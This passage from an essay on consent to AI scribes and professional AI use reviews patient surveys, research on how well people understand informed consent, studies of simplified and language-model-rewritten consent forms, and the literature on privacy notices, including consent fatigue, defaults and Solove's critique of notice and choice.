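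The higher of the two consent figures can mislead when cited alone. Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, surveyed 1,893 patients at UC Davis Health in California before it introduced a scribe. They described a device that looks like a mobile phone, listens when the doctor activates it and creates notes for the doctor to review. Their deliberately simple description did not name a vendor or mention storage. Forty-eight per cent of patients expected the tool to improve their visits, 33 per cent were neutral and 19 per cent expected it to make them worse. Leiserowitz and colleagues conclude that most patients would accept a scribe after appropriate education. They cite NYU Langone's 81.6 per cent in support but do not mention that agreement there fell to 55.3 per cent when patients learned more.

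### Why professionals often cannot say more

Many professionals do not know enough to give the longer description. At NYU Langone, many clinicians were unsure how the vendor stored or secured the data, and wanted to know more before using the tool with patients. In Toronto, some doctors had training materials from clinics that had endorsed a particular scribe, but most had tried products on their own and understood them to varying degrees. One doctor at a rural walk-in clinic did not feel confident answering questions about storage and access from patients with mental or sexual health concerns, who may have the most to lose if a recording gets out.

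Only 66 per cent of the New Zealand respondents who answered the question had read the scribe's terms and conditions before using it. Rochelle Style, a bioethicist and lawyer who worked on the survey, told eHealthNews.nz that a doctor who has not read the critical terms cannot properly obtain a patient's consent.

New Zealand doctors gave their patients different accounts of data security. Some said that "no information is stored", others that the data were "encrypted", and one compared the risk to that of using Gmail. Yet 97 per cent of respondents with experience of AI scribes had used the same product, Nabla. Some of the differences may reflect how doctors worked, since at least one avoided saying names and paused the recording when identifying details came up. But a company that stores no data has none to keep encrypted, so the statements are unlikely to have all been accurate. Ballantyne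 and colleagues suggest that doctors may introduce errors when they simplify the explanation for patients.

Other professionals ask how client data is handled and get no answer. Several Kaiser mental health workers told American Community Media, in a report published by The Markup, that the consent process did not cover where or how long Kaiser keeps recordings or who has access to them, partly because Kaiser had not told the workers. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland, had asked about privacy protections in meetings with management. She said managers replied that Kaiser complied with the rules and that its technology experts would deal with the rest. Pacheco said Kaiser refused her requests too. When a colleague of hers raised concerns, a supervisor replied that it was unprofessional to bring personal beliefs about AI to work.

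Marcucci-Morris has a stake in the dispute. She sits on her union's bargaining committee, does not use the scribe, and belongs to a group of workers who held a one-day strike over AI in March 2026. But her colleague Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic who likes the tool, also questions why the recordings still exist long after she has finished with them. In Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*, Whelan called the scribe's draft notes "pretty darn good" but wanted Kaiser to destroy the recordings once she had completed her note.

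Kaiser told American Community Media that it stores recordings for no longer than 14 days and does not use the data to train AI models. When Proof News asked about retention, a spokesperson said only that Kaiser kept documentation for "a limited period" before deleting it. If the therapists' account is right, Kaiser told reporters about the 14-day limit but had not told the people responsible for getting consent, who could have explained it to patients in one sentence.

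Looking up the vendor's public policy might not have helped the Kaiser therapists. Abridge's privacy policy allows it to use de-identified conversations to develop products, including machine learning tools, but Kaiser says Abridge does not train its models on Kaiser patients' data. A therapist who relied on the policy would have given patients the wrong answer. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, says agreements between health systems and vendors vary widely on training, retention, sharing and what happens to the data when a contract ends. Patients often have little access to those terms, and the Kaiser therapists seem to have had little more.

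Employers can give professionals much of the information they need to answer clients' questions about an AI tool. After its survey, UC Davis Health told clinicians about the AI scribe's security and retention policies so that they could answer the questions it expected from patients. A lawyer or doctor who buys a tool independently has no employer to provide this information, but can at least read the contract.

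### Reasons to say little

Even well-informed professionals have reasons to keep the explanation short, most obviously time. The doctor at the rural walk-in clinic estimated that explaining the scribe to a new patient took 2 to 5 minutes of a 10-to-15-minute appointment. In New Zealand, 47 per cent of respondents who had tried a scribe thought that using it for every appointment could save between 30 minutes and two hours a day. At the doctor's estimate, explaining it to ten new patients would take 20 to 50 minutes, which could cancel a saving of 30 minutes. Patients who already know the tool need less explanation, so time is a stronger objection in a walk-in clinic than in a family practice.

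Some professionals also fear that asking will alarm people. An internist at NYU Langone said that many patients agree readily but others want to know why the doctor has to ask, and concluded that "The asking in itself causes suspicion". A patient in the same study thought that raising the subject openly would improve the visit. These are opinions, and Lawrence and colleagues did not measure patients' trust before and after a request. Failing to ask can also damage trust. Pacheco noticed that her doctor seemed uncomfortable after she objected to the recording, and she later changed doctors.

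A clinician may also need the patient to agree. Marcucci-Morris, who represents colleagues in workplace investigations, told American Community Media that managers often recommend Abridge to therapists who are behind on their notes, as a way to save time and avoid further discipline. Kaiser says the scribe is optional for both clinicians and patients, but a therapist trying to avoid discipline has little reason to dwell on facts that might lead a patient to refuse.

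According to Marcucci-Morris, Kaiser trains clinicians to present the tool as a help to the doctor. Patients hear that it reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families, and she thinks this makes them feel guilty about declining. Some doctors at NYU Langone also noticed that patients wanted to help, though they didn't describe this as pressure. One reported that patients say "Anything to help you, Doc". These benefits are often real, and telling patients about them is reasonable. But a request that describes them without mentioning storage or the vendor gives patients only reasons to agree.

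In law firms, the incentive is more often money. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey, half of legal professionals saw AI as a threat to billing and revenue. Warren reports that one corporate chief legal officer feared firms would finish work faster with AI but charge for the hours it would otherwise have taken. A firm that tells clients about AI therefore invites questions about its fees. Clients may also tell it to stop. At 41 per cent of law firms and 37 per cent of tax firms, some clients had told the firm to use AI and others had told it not to. But firms may be overestimating this risk, since more than half of corporate legal staff wanted their outside firms to use AI.

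The vendor knows most about the data but usually doesn't take part directly in the consent conversation. Lawrence and colleagues reviewed scribe companies' materials and found that most companies left consent to the hospital system. The clinician therefore spends the time and faces patients' questions, even though the vendor gains a customer if patients agree.

### What people want to be told

The surveys suggest that most people would like more information than they usually get. At NYU Langone, 99 of the 103 patients rated how the tool uses audio as important or very important to their decision, 99 said the same about where the audio goes, and 101 about who has access. The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* cites earlier research in which people wanted to be told about AI in health care more than about the use of their tissue samples or health information. Business clients also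 expect to be informed. In a KPMG survey of 468 general counsel and other senior legal leaders, 82 per cent expected law firms to track and share their use of AI on client matters, according to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2026).

A small English study found much less demand. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, gave a questionnaire to 55 adults waiting at a hospital fracture clinic. Of the 54 who completed this part, 28 wanted to know if their clinician was using an AI scribe, 13 did not mind, and 13 preferred not to know. Fracture patients may discuss little that they want to keep private, so the result might not apply to therapy.

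The patients' answers also conflict with each other. When Kathiramalai and colleagues asked how often clinicians should seek consent, 36 patients chose every visit or every time the clinician uses the tool. At least eight of them had not said they wanted to know about the tool, although they could not consent to it without knowing it was there. Some patients may have meant that they did not want a long explanation. On a separate question, 32 agreed that the clinician should explain how AI is used and 8 disagreed.

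These preferences are easier to satisfy if patients get the details before the appointment. In the UC Davis survey, 43 per cent wanted to hear about the scribe when they booked, 32 per cent on reaching the examination room and 15 per cent on arriving at the clinic. Most respondents were over 50 and all used email, so other patients might choose differently. Lawrence and colleagues recommend informing patients before the visit, for instance through the hospital's online portal, and again just before it starts. Patients who want details about storage and vendors could then read them in advance, and the doctor could ask a short question in the room. An internist in the study cautioned that people sometimes agree to a consent form sent before the visit without reading it.

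## Whether people understand what they agree to

An explanation protects clients only if they understand it. Researchers have tested understanding most thoroughly in clinical trials, where participants normally receive a written form and can discuss it with staff. Patients who agree to an AI scribe often hear only a sentence or two, so the trial results show how well people understand after a much more elaborate process.

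### What trial participants understand

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies that tested trial participants, or the parents of child participants, on what they had agreed to. About three-quarters understood that they could withdraw at any time (75.8 per cent), that they were taking part in research (74.7 per cent) and that taking part was voluntary (74.7 per cent). Fewer understood the trial's purpose (69.6 per cent), its risks and side effects (67.0 per cent) or confidentiality (66.2 per cent), meaning that the researchers would not reveal their personal information. Only 53.3 per cent understood what a placebo was, and 52.1 per cent understood randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment.

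These are separate averages for each element. In any one trial, the share of participants who understood everything cannot exceed the share who understood the hardest element, so in many trials probably fewer than half understood everything. People with less education were less likely to understand randomisation and the right to withdraw, and critically ill people were less likely to understand confidentiality.

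Understanding did not improve over the 30 years. Tam and colleagues suggest that understanding may have reached its ceiling, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may have made too little effort, or the analysis may have missed a real improvement.

A newer analysis, *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), combined 117 studies with 22,118 participants and produced very different figures.

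| Element | Tam and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 97.5% |
| Taking part in research | 74.7% | 91.4% |
| Participation is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.3% |
| The trial compares treatments | 62.9% | 68.1% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 39.4% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 4.8% |

Participants are unlikely to have changed this much in ten years, especially as the second analysis updates the first and probably includes many of the same studies. The difference may lie in how the researchers combined the results. Wu and colleagues put the true figure for confidentiality between 97.1 and 97.9 per cent, whereas Tam and colleagues put it between 55.3 and 75.7 per cent. The narrower range is hard to believe because studies in this field vary so widely, and a few very large studies may have dominated the estimate. Both analyses found that participants understood randomisation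 and placebo least. People have most trouble with the workings of a trial that they cannot observe.

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that had used questionnaires to test what trial participants understood, and the results varied widely. In a rheumatology study in Argentina, 10 per cent of participants understood randomisation, compared with 96 per cent in one group of American volunteers for an HIV vaccine trial. In Mali, 85 per cent of urban participants and 21 per cent of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. Overall, only a small minority of participants clearly understood everything they had agreed to.

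Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think patients in ordinary care probably understand no more than trial participants, because trial staff are likely to explain more thoroughly. This is plausible for surgery. But an AI scribe is simpler than a drug trial, and most patients can probably understand that software is recording the visit and writing the doctor's notes. What happens to the recording afterwards is probably harder to understand, as randomisation is in a trial, because the patient never sees it.

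### How researchers measure understanding

Asking people whether they understand is the easiest method but also the least reliable. In the Argentine study, 51.4 per cent of the 105 patients rated their own knowledge of the trial as high. When the researchers tested them, 14.3 per cent showed a high level of knowledge and 27.6 per cent a low one.

Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, found the same overconfidence. They gave 334 US adults one of three consent forms for the same drug trial and asked them to imagine they were considering joining. In each group, between 93 and 96 per cent felt well informed, although the groups' average test scores ranged from 66 to 79 per cent.

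People's ratings of their own understanding are somewhat informative. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) had 275 Romanian adults read a description of a medical procedure online and answer eight questions about it. Those who thought they had understood it better tended to score higher, but the correlation was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so a professional could not rely on one client's confidence. The average score was high, at 6.81 out of 8, perhaps because the text was short and most participants were city dwellers with degrees.

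Tests also differ in whether they measure recognition, where people choose from a list of answers and can guess, or recall, where they have to produce the answer themselves. In Tam and colleagues' analysis, 67.0 per cent of participants understood the risks of the trial, but only 54.9 per cent could name one. Participants also did worse on open questions about the trial's purpose and their right to withdraw. Recall is the more useful measure here, since a patient deciding what to say in front of a microphone has no list of answers to choose from.

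Some researchers let participants consult the consent form during the test. In an Italian study of 60 neurology patients, about 97 per cent of those who found the answer in the text understood the benefits of the trial, compared with about 35 per cent of those who did not. This kind of test is fair if the client keeps the document and can check it later, as with a law firm's consent form. It is a poor guide to what a patient has learned from a spoken request, because the patient has no document to check.

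A client may know the facts in an explanation and still miss what follows from them. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025), people who had read a form or watched a video answered about 90 per cent of the 11 factual questions correctly, but about 35 per cent of each group correctly answered the one question that required an inference. A single question is thin evidence.

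The later researchers tested participants, the fewer could name a risk or understood confidentiality. Researchers also use many different questionnaires. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies and found only three tools with high-quality evidence that they measure understanding accurately and consistently. The most widely used questionnaire, the Quality of Informed Consent, was not one of them. This is another reason to treat any single percentage with caution and to give more weight to trials that compare two methods using the same test.

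### Simpler forms

In *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to improve consent and could combine the results of 22. They used the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The effect was 1.73 for improved consent forms, 0.53 for longer discussions, and 0.30 for video and computer presentations, though the last could have been due to chance.

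An effect of 1.73 is very large, and the individual trials do not support it. Nishimura and colleagues list average scores for 21 comparisons between a standard form and a changed one, usually a simplified version. The median gain was 3 percentage points. All the large gains from simpler wording came from simulations, in which people read a form for a study they were not joining. For example, hospital employees who read a shorter form in 1969 scored 67 per cent, against 45 per cent for those who read the original. Seven comparisons involved real decisions. In six of them, the changed form raised scores by 3 points at most, and one of the six, which used larger print, lowered them by 6. Scores rose by 17 points in the seventh, but it tested whether new mothers understood more when they had to opt out of a study instead of opting in.

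The strongest reason not to rely on plainer wording is that it has done little for patients making real decisions, though it may help volunteers who are reading carefully for a test. Patients who are worried about their illness, or who already trust their doctor, may not read the form closely however clear it is.

The trial by Emanuel and colleagues is some of the best evidence for rewriting consent forms. The original form, which Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a real trial of a stroke drug, was 21 pages long and written for readers with nearly 11 years of schooling. Two new versions, of 14 and 3 pages, used shorter sentences, simpler words and tables. Readers of the 14-page form answered 79.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 65.7 per cent for the original and 69.3 per cent for the 3-page form. The difference between the 3-page form and the original could have been due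 to chance. Of those given the 14-page form, 68.2 per cent correctly identified the drug's most common risk, compared with 31.1 per cent of those given the original.

Cutting the text further did not help, so good explanations need some length. But the 14-page form takes about 17 minutes to read, longer than many medical appointments. The participants were not patients. They knew the researchers would test them, and a timer on each page encouraged them to read it. The result shows how much a better form can teach people who read it, and the gain would probably be smaller in a busy clinic.

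### Conversation and teach-back

Longer conversations have improved understanding more than simpler forms when people faced a real decision. In one trial that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, a telephone call from a cancer nurse raised patients' average understanding score from 66 to 83 per cent. In another, an extra conversation with the doctor who was enrolling patients with HIV raised the average only from 60 to 63 per cent. The nurse's call may have worked better because it came separately, when patients had had time to think of questions.

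In teach-back, the professional asks the client to explain the information in their own words and corrects any mistakes. This reveals misunderstandings that a longer explanation would not. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) cite a synthesis of trials in which all three methods based on teach-back, or on a quiz with feedback, improved patients' understanding, as did 11 of 13 interactive digital tools.

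These counts show whether an improvement was statistically significant, and some of the improvements were small. In the largest of the three trials, Fink and colleagues (2010) had doctors ask surgical patients in the United States to repeat back key information before signing. These patients scored 71.4 per cent, against 68.2 per cent for those who went through the usual process. Kesänen and colleagues (2016) found a much larger improvement among Finnish patients awaiting back surgery, who took a knowledge test and then went through the answers with a nurse by telephone. On admission to hospital, these patients scored 21.6 out of 27 on average, against 15.4 for patients who had received only the usual education, and most of the gap remained six months later.

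The three methods added an average of 2.3, 2.6 and 21 minutes to the consultation. Even two extra minutes would be unwelcome in primary care. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, 15 of the 17 doctors already described introducing the scribe and getting consent as a demand on the appointment. Doctors also seem slow to adopt teach-back. According to *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, only 17 per cent of internal medicine residents in a 2021 survey routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

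Asking to use an AI scribe requires less explanation than asking to operate, so a single question might be enough to check the patient's understanding. A doctor could ask, "Can you tell me where the recording goes after today?" If the patient replies that it stays on the doctor's phone, the doctor knows what to correct. This works only if the doctor knows where the recording goes, and many do not.

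### Video and electronic consent

Video has been less useful than its popularity suggests. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to read an electronic consent text alone or with a video featuring a physician, a patient or an animation. Among the 884 participants analysed, 87.3 per cent of those who had only the text scored at least 5 out of 7 for comprehension, compared with 83.9 to 87.2 per cent in the three video groups. Most people did well with the text alone, which left little room for improvement.

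Electronic consent has somewhat better results. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* (2023) found 20 studies that compared it with paper, and people did not understand significantly less in any of them, though some studies found no significant difference and others did not test for one. In one of these studies, the 50 participants did no better on a knowledge test after electronic consent, but they rated their own understanding more highly on two of four topics. A clinic that judged its electronic form by asking patients how well they understood would have concluded that the form improved understanding.

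### Forms rewritten by language models

Language models can simplify a consent form in seconds. In *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4 to rewrite surgical consent forms at the average American reading level without changing their meaning. Three medical reviewers and a malpractice defence lawyer compared the versions. Koliou and colleagues report that GPT-4 lowered the median reading grade of forms from 15 academic medical centres from 13.9, which is university level, to 8.9.

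Reading grade is calculated from features of the text, such as sentence length, and does not measure what a patient learns. Koliou and colleagues reviewed several such rewriting studies and found none that showed patients understood better. A simpler form can also lose content. In a Korean study of forms for liver surgery, a model's edits improved two readability scores, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower than before.

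Studies that did ask readers have often relied on the readers' own opinion of how well they understood. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey in which more than 80 per cent of participants said that GPT-4's summaries of cancer trial forms had improved their understanding. The model made mistakes when it went beyond the original text. Almost everyone in the trial by Emanuel and colleagues felt well informed, including those who scored worst, so the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of what the readers had learned.

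The most promising use of language models is to answer patients' questions. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (2026) describes a randomised trial of consent to coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could question GPT-3 about the procedure understood its risks better than patients who had the usual conversation with a physician, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. This result fits the evidence that interactive methods teach more than documents do. Current models are far more capable and would probably explain the risks better.

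A patient who asks a chatbot about an AI scribe may describe the problem they do not want recorded, and the chatbot's provider then receives it. In a simulated consent conversation with GPT-4 about a tonsillectomy, 86 per cent of participants found the information clear, but only 42 per cent felt reassured about data security. A clinic could reduce the risk by running the chatbot on a system that keeps no conversations, or by providing written answers to common questions.

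### What carries over to AI processing

The questions researchers ask trial participants would not detect the misunderstandings that matter most with AI tools. Tam and colleagues counted participants as understanding confidentiality if they knew that their personal information would not be revealed. By that standard, a patient could be counted as understanding the confidentiality of a recorded consultation without knowing that an outside company holds the recording, how long the company keeps it, or whether it may use a de-identified copy to improve its product. So a high score for confidentiality in drug trials, even the 97.5 per cent that Wu and colleagues report, is not evidence that people understand what happens to data given to an AI vendor.

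Most surveys on AI scribes have not asked whether patients understand them. Lawrence and colleagues measured whether patients in New York would agree to a scribe and what worried them, and Leiserowitz and colleagues measured whether patients in California expected one to improve their visits. Kathiramalai and colleagues did ask about understanding in the English fracture clinic, but they only had patients rate their own. Of the 54 who answered, 6 said they understood how these tools work "very well", 20 "somewhat", 20 "not really" and 8 "not at all". Judging by the Argentine patients, even those six may have overestimated their understanding. None of these results shows how many patients could say who receives the recording or when it is deleted.

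In the New York survey, at least half of the patients who accepted the scribe after a short description did not want the vendor to have their data. Some of them knew that a tool would record them but had probably not realised that the vendor would receive their data, much like the people in the rheumatology study who knew the facts but could not draw the inference.

Researchers could settle this with an inexpensive study. After a clinic's normal consent request, they could ask patients open questions about which company receives the recording, how long the company keeps it, what else it may do with it, and what would happen if the patient said no. Repeating the questions a few weeks later would show how much patients remember at the next visit, when a doctor may assume that the earlier explanation still holds. The same questions would work for clients of law firms and tax preparers, though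 the answers might differ, since some clients, such as a company's in-house lawyer, are used to reading contracts.

### Why data risks are harder to explain than surgical ones

Koliou and colleagues advise surgeons to express a risk as a number of patients out of a total, over a fixed period, and to say how uncertain that figure is. Surgeons can often do this because hospitals count infections and deaths after operations, but no comparable count exists for leaked recordings or re-identified transcripts. A doctor can therefore say only that these harms are possible and probably rare, which gives the patient little to weigh against the benefit of a more attentive doctor.

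Data harms can also be slow to appear and hard to trace. A wound infection usually shows within weeks, and the patient knows which operation caused it. A transcript might surface years later in a custody dispute, or a stolen recording might be used for blackmail, and the patient may never learn where it came from. Patients therefore have little personal experience to draw on, and doctors seldom see the consequences of their past explanations.

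The risk from a recording also depends on a contract between the clinic and the vendor, which they may renegotiate without the patient. The risks of an operation stem from what the surgeon did that day, but the risk from a recording continues for as long as a copy exists. A patient may correctly understand that the vendor deletes audio after 14 days, and then be wrong a year later because the clinic has changed products.

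The vendor's name, how long the vendor keeps the data and whether it trains its models on them can each be explained in one short sentence, and a patient could repeat them back. It is harder to convey how much these facts matter. Consent could therefore work reasonably well for patients with a clear objection, such as not wanting a company to keep recordings of their voice, since they need only the facts. It works less well for patients who would object only if the danger were serious, because nobody can tell them how serious it is.

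Advice to shorten consent forms needs adjusting when the request is to use AI on confidential data. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, 13.6 per cent of people given the long form wanted less information about privacy, compared with 4.7 per cent of those given the 14-page form. Emanuel and colleagues take this as a reason for research ethics boards to cut their standard privacy text. That is sensible in a trial of a stroke drug, where the main danger is the drug. But patients asked to accept an AI scribe are mainly deciding where their data can go, and those given a form that left this out could still score very well on a test of everything else.

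## What repeated consent requests do

Most patients have answered consent requests online for years before a doctor first asks to record a visit. Websites rely on notice and choice, where an organisation publishes what it does with data and people accept or decline. In the United States, this approach grew out of a decision by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to let internet companies regulate themselves in the late 1990s. The Commission hoped that people would compare privacy policies and favour sites with better ones, so that competition would improve privacy for everyone. People behaved differently, and the record of what they did is the largest body of evidence on consent at scale.

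### The cost of reading

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take an American to read, once a year, the privacy policy of every website they visited. Audience data suggested that the average user visited 59 different sites a month at work and 112 at home. McDonald and Cranor multiplied these figures by 12, then cut the work figure by about a third and the home figure by about a quarter because people return to many of the same sites. This gave 1,462 sites a year. They found that the policies of 75 popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

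2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 10 minutes per policy

1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

Shorter and longer assumptions gave a range of 181 to 304 hours. The central figure is 40 minutes a day, at a time when Americans spent about 72 minutes a day online. Skimming each policy to answer one simple question would still have taken 154 hours. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours for full reading, which does not match its own calculation.)

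The estimate is rough because McDonald and Cranor had no annual count of sites and scaled up from monthly data, and several sites may share one policy. Someone who worries only about credit card theft can also skip the policies of sites that never ask for a card number. Even a tenth of the estimate, though, would be about three working days a year. Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, told Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, that even she does not spend 244 hours a year reading them.

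### Who opens the terms

Some economists argue that contract terms can be fair even if most buyers don't read them. If enough careful buyers do, a seller who can't tell them apart from careless ones will offer everyone fair terms to avoid losing the careful ones. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested this "informed minority" argument on software licences. They used January 2007 browsing records from 45,091 US households that visited the websites of 66 software companies. The records showed every page each user opened and for how long.

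Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers looked at the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers, or about 0.05 per cent. Their highest figure for retailers, using their strictest definition of a shopper, was 0.17 per cent. The median visitor who opened a licence spent 29 seconds on it, although the average licence would take about nine minutes to read. In theoretical examples, roughly 20 to 30 per cent of buyers must be informed to influence sellers. The study left out shops that made buyers click "I agree" next to the licence, so it measured how many people went looking for the terms. A larger version, published in 2014 and covering 90 companies, again found one or two readers in every 1,000 shoppers. The researchers concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding the terms, because finding them online takes almost no effort.

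A patient who skips an AI vendor's terms might similarly hope that other patients have checked them, but the software figures suggest that few have.

People also skip terms that appear in front of them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to sign up to NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" button let them accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74 per cent used it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that would have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, though they would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. The terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment and allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency. They report that 98 per cent missed these clauses and 93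 per cent agreed to the terms.

People may take less care when they join a network for a survey than when they join one they intend to use. Even so, the few who declined the terms had read them for 90 seconds longer than those who accepted, so attention seems to have made some difference. People who were already suspicious may also have read for longer.

### Habit and fatigue

Habituated people respond to a familiar request automatically, without considering what this one asks. This differs from skipping a policy to save time, which can be sensible. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog, varying features such as how politely it asked and whether the buttons suggested a voluntary decision. Users were more likely to accept the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement. Polite wording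 and buttons that presented a real choice made them less likely to accept, contrary to what social psychology would predict.

Böhme and Köpsell think that years of having to accept licence agreements to install software had taught users to click the same way whenever they saw something similar. They inferred this habit from the pattern of responses, and did not measure how many agreements each user had seen. Their explanation is plausible, especially as people who install a privacy tool probably care more than most about what they accept. If it is right, a scribe consent form that looks like the other forms on a clinic's registration tablet will get the same automatic answer.

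Consent fatigue is the decline in attention to consent requests as people meet more of them. The most direct test is *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025). Its 563 US participants installed a browser extension that displayed its own banners asking about cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise and track visitors. Where possible, the extension passed their answers on to the sites, so their choices had consequences. Participants visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. During that week, the extension showed one group a banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other at most once every 60 minutes.

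The first group saw banners on 53 per cent of the sites they visited and the second on 30 per cent. Both groups accepted, rejected and closed the banners at about the same rates. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in exposure may have been too small to reveal fatigue. However, a comparison of each participant with their own earlier behaviour suggests fatigue. For every ten further sites, the share of banners that people closed without choosing rose by 2.3 percentage points, and the share on which they accepted everything fell by 2 points.

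This second pattern does not come from random assignment, and Farronato and colleagues think participants were probably losing interest in the study. Because the study consisted mostly of banners, this is hard to distinguish from losing interest in the banners themselves. The evidence suggests that attention declines over a long series of requests, but it doesn't show that asking about half as often would restore it.

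### When the default decides

If people answer consent requests without thinking, their answers depend heavily on the default. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, about 62 per cent of popular European websites displayed cookie notices. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. One experiment let visitors choose which categories of cookies or which outside companies to allow. When the boxes were already ticked, about 30 per cent of mobile users and 10 per cent of desktop users accepted everything. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1 per cent did.

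Neither figure measures what visitors wanted. Most spent less than 10 seconds on the site, and many ignored the notice. Its position also affected how many people responded. In an earlier experiment, 37.1 per cent of visitors responded to a notice in the bottom left corner, compared with 2.9 per cent for a bar across the top. Utz and colleagues think the corner notice got more responses because it covered text people were trying to read.

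Defaults can also leave people with choices they later regret. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) showed 150 university students consent dialogs with or without a highlighted button that selected everything. Those who saw the button accepted more uses of their data, remembered their choices less accurately and were more likely to regret them.

People who dismiss a consent request may also misunderstand what dismissing it does. In the US field experiment, participants closed 22 per cent of neutrally designed banners during ordinary browsing. About half of the participants (52.2 per cent) believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, but most US sites treat it as acceptance. A clinic that relies on a poster and treats silence as agreement could cause the same misunderstanding, since a patient who says nothing may assume that nobody will record the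 visit.

### Solove's argument

The law professor Daniel Solove argues that better notices cannot solve the problem. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he uses "privacy self-management" to describe laws that give people rights to notice, access and consent, then leave them to protect their own interests. He accepts that people read little and make poor decisions about privacy, but his stronger argument is that even a well-informed, rational person could not manage their privacy this way.

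One reason is that people deal with hundreds of organisations and cannot investigate each, even if they might manage their privacy well with one. The other reason is that many harms come from combining data. A shopper may reasonably let a supermarket record her purchases and an app record her sleep. Neither dataset shows that she is pregnant, but a company that buys both might guess it. She could not have weighed that risk when either organisation asked, because it depended on data held elsewhere and on a later buyer she had never heard of.

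Solove did not conclude that the law should simply forbid such uses, because people have good reasons to share data. The dilemma in his title is that consent fails to give people meaningful control, but a ban can also take control away by overriding their choices.

His later article, *Murky Consent* (2024), proposes a middle position in which the law treats most consent to data use as weak. Solove argues that most such consent is a fiction, even under laws that require a clear "yes", such as the GDPR. Weak consent would permit only limited uses of the data, and a court or regulator could readily find it invalid. The organisation would also owe the person duties whatever they had agreed to, including loyalty and a duty to avoid unreasonable risk. With an AI scribe, a patient's agreement might let the vendor produce the note, but the vendor would still have to protect the recording and could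 not use the transcript against the patient's interests.

### The case for better choices

Other researchers think organisations have not yet tested choice under fair conditions. Florian Schaub, quoted in the University of Michigan's *How to create better privacy policies* (2017), agrees that current policies inform people badly but thinks clearer ones are possible. Utz and colleagues recommend notices with unticked boxes, grouped by purpose. Their argument has some force, because 57.4 per cent of the 1,000 real notices they examined steered visitors towards accepting, and poor choices on such notices are weak evidence of how people would choose on fair ones.

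Farronato and colleagues also found participants better informed than Solove's account might suggest. Fewer than 4 per cent were unsure what cookies do. Over three-quarters could name a drawback of sharing data, most often a loss of privacy, and about 70 per cent mentioned personalised advertising as a benefit. When a neutral banner offered all the options during everyday browsing, participants accepted everything 61 per cent of the time, so many people may not mind sharing their data.

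These findings address only part of Solove's argument. Good design can make one request fair and understandable, but it does not reduce the number of requests and cannot show people what a company will later infer by combining their data. People may also know that cookies reduce privacy without knowing which companies will end up with the data.

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar, 2016), a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner with the same title as the NameDrop study, accepts Solove's comparison of privacy policies to homework. Obar suggests that services could help people manage consent, just as services help millions of Canadians with complicated tax forms every year. In professional work, a lawyer or doctor can already provide this help by reading a vendor's terms once on behalf of every client. This is far more efficient than expecting each client to read the terms, provided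 that the professional actually reads them.

### Asking once

If the number of requests is the problem, a person could state a preference once and let software repeat it. Earlier attempts at this did badly. One standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, put privacy policies into a form that browsers could check against the user's preferences, but McDonald and Cranor note that most users never became familiar with it. Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked sites not to track the user, failed because sites did not respect it. Global Privacy Control, a newer signal that Mozilla has built into its browser, has some legal support in California.

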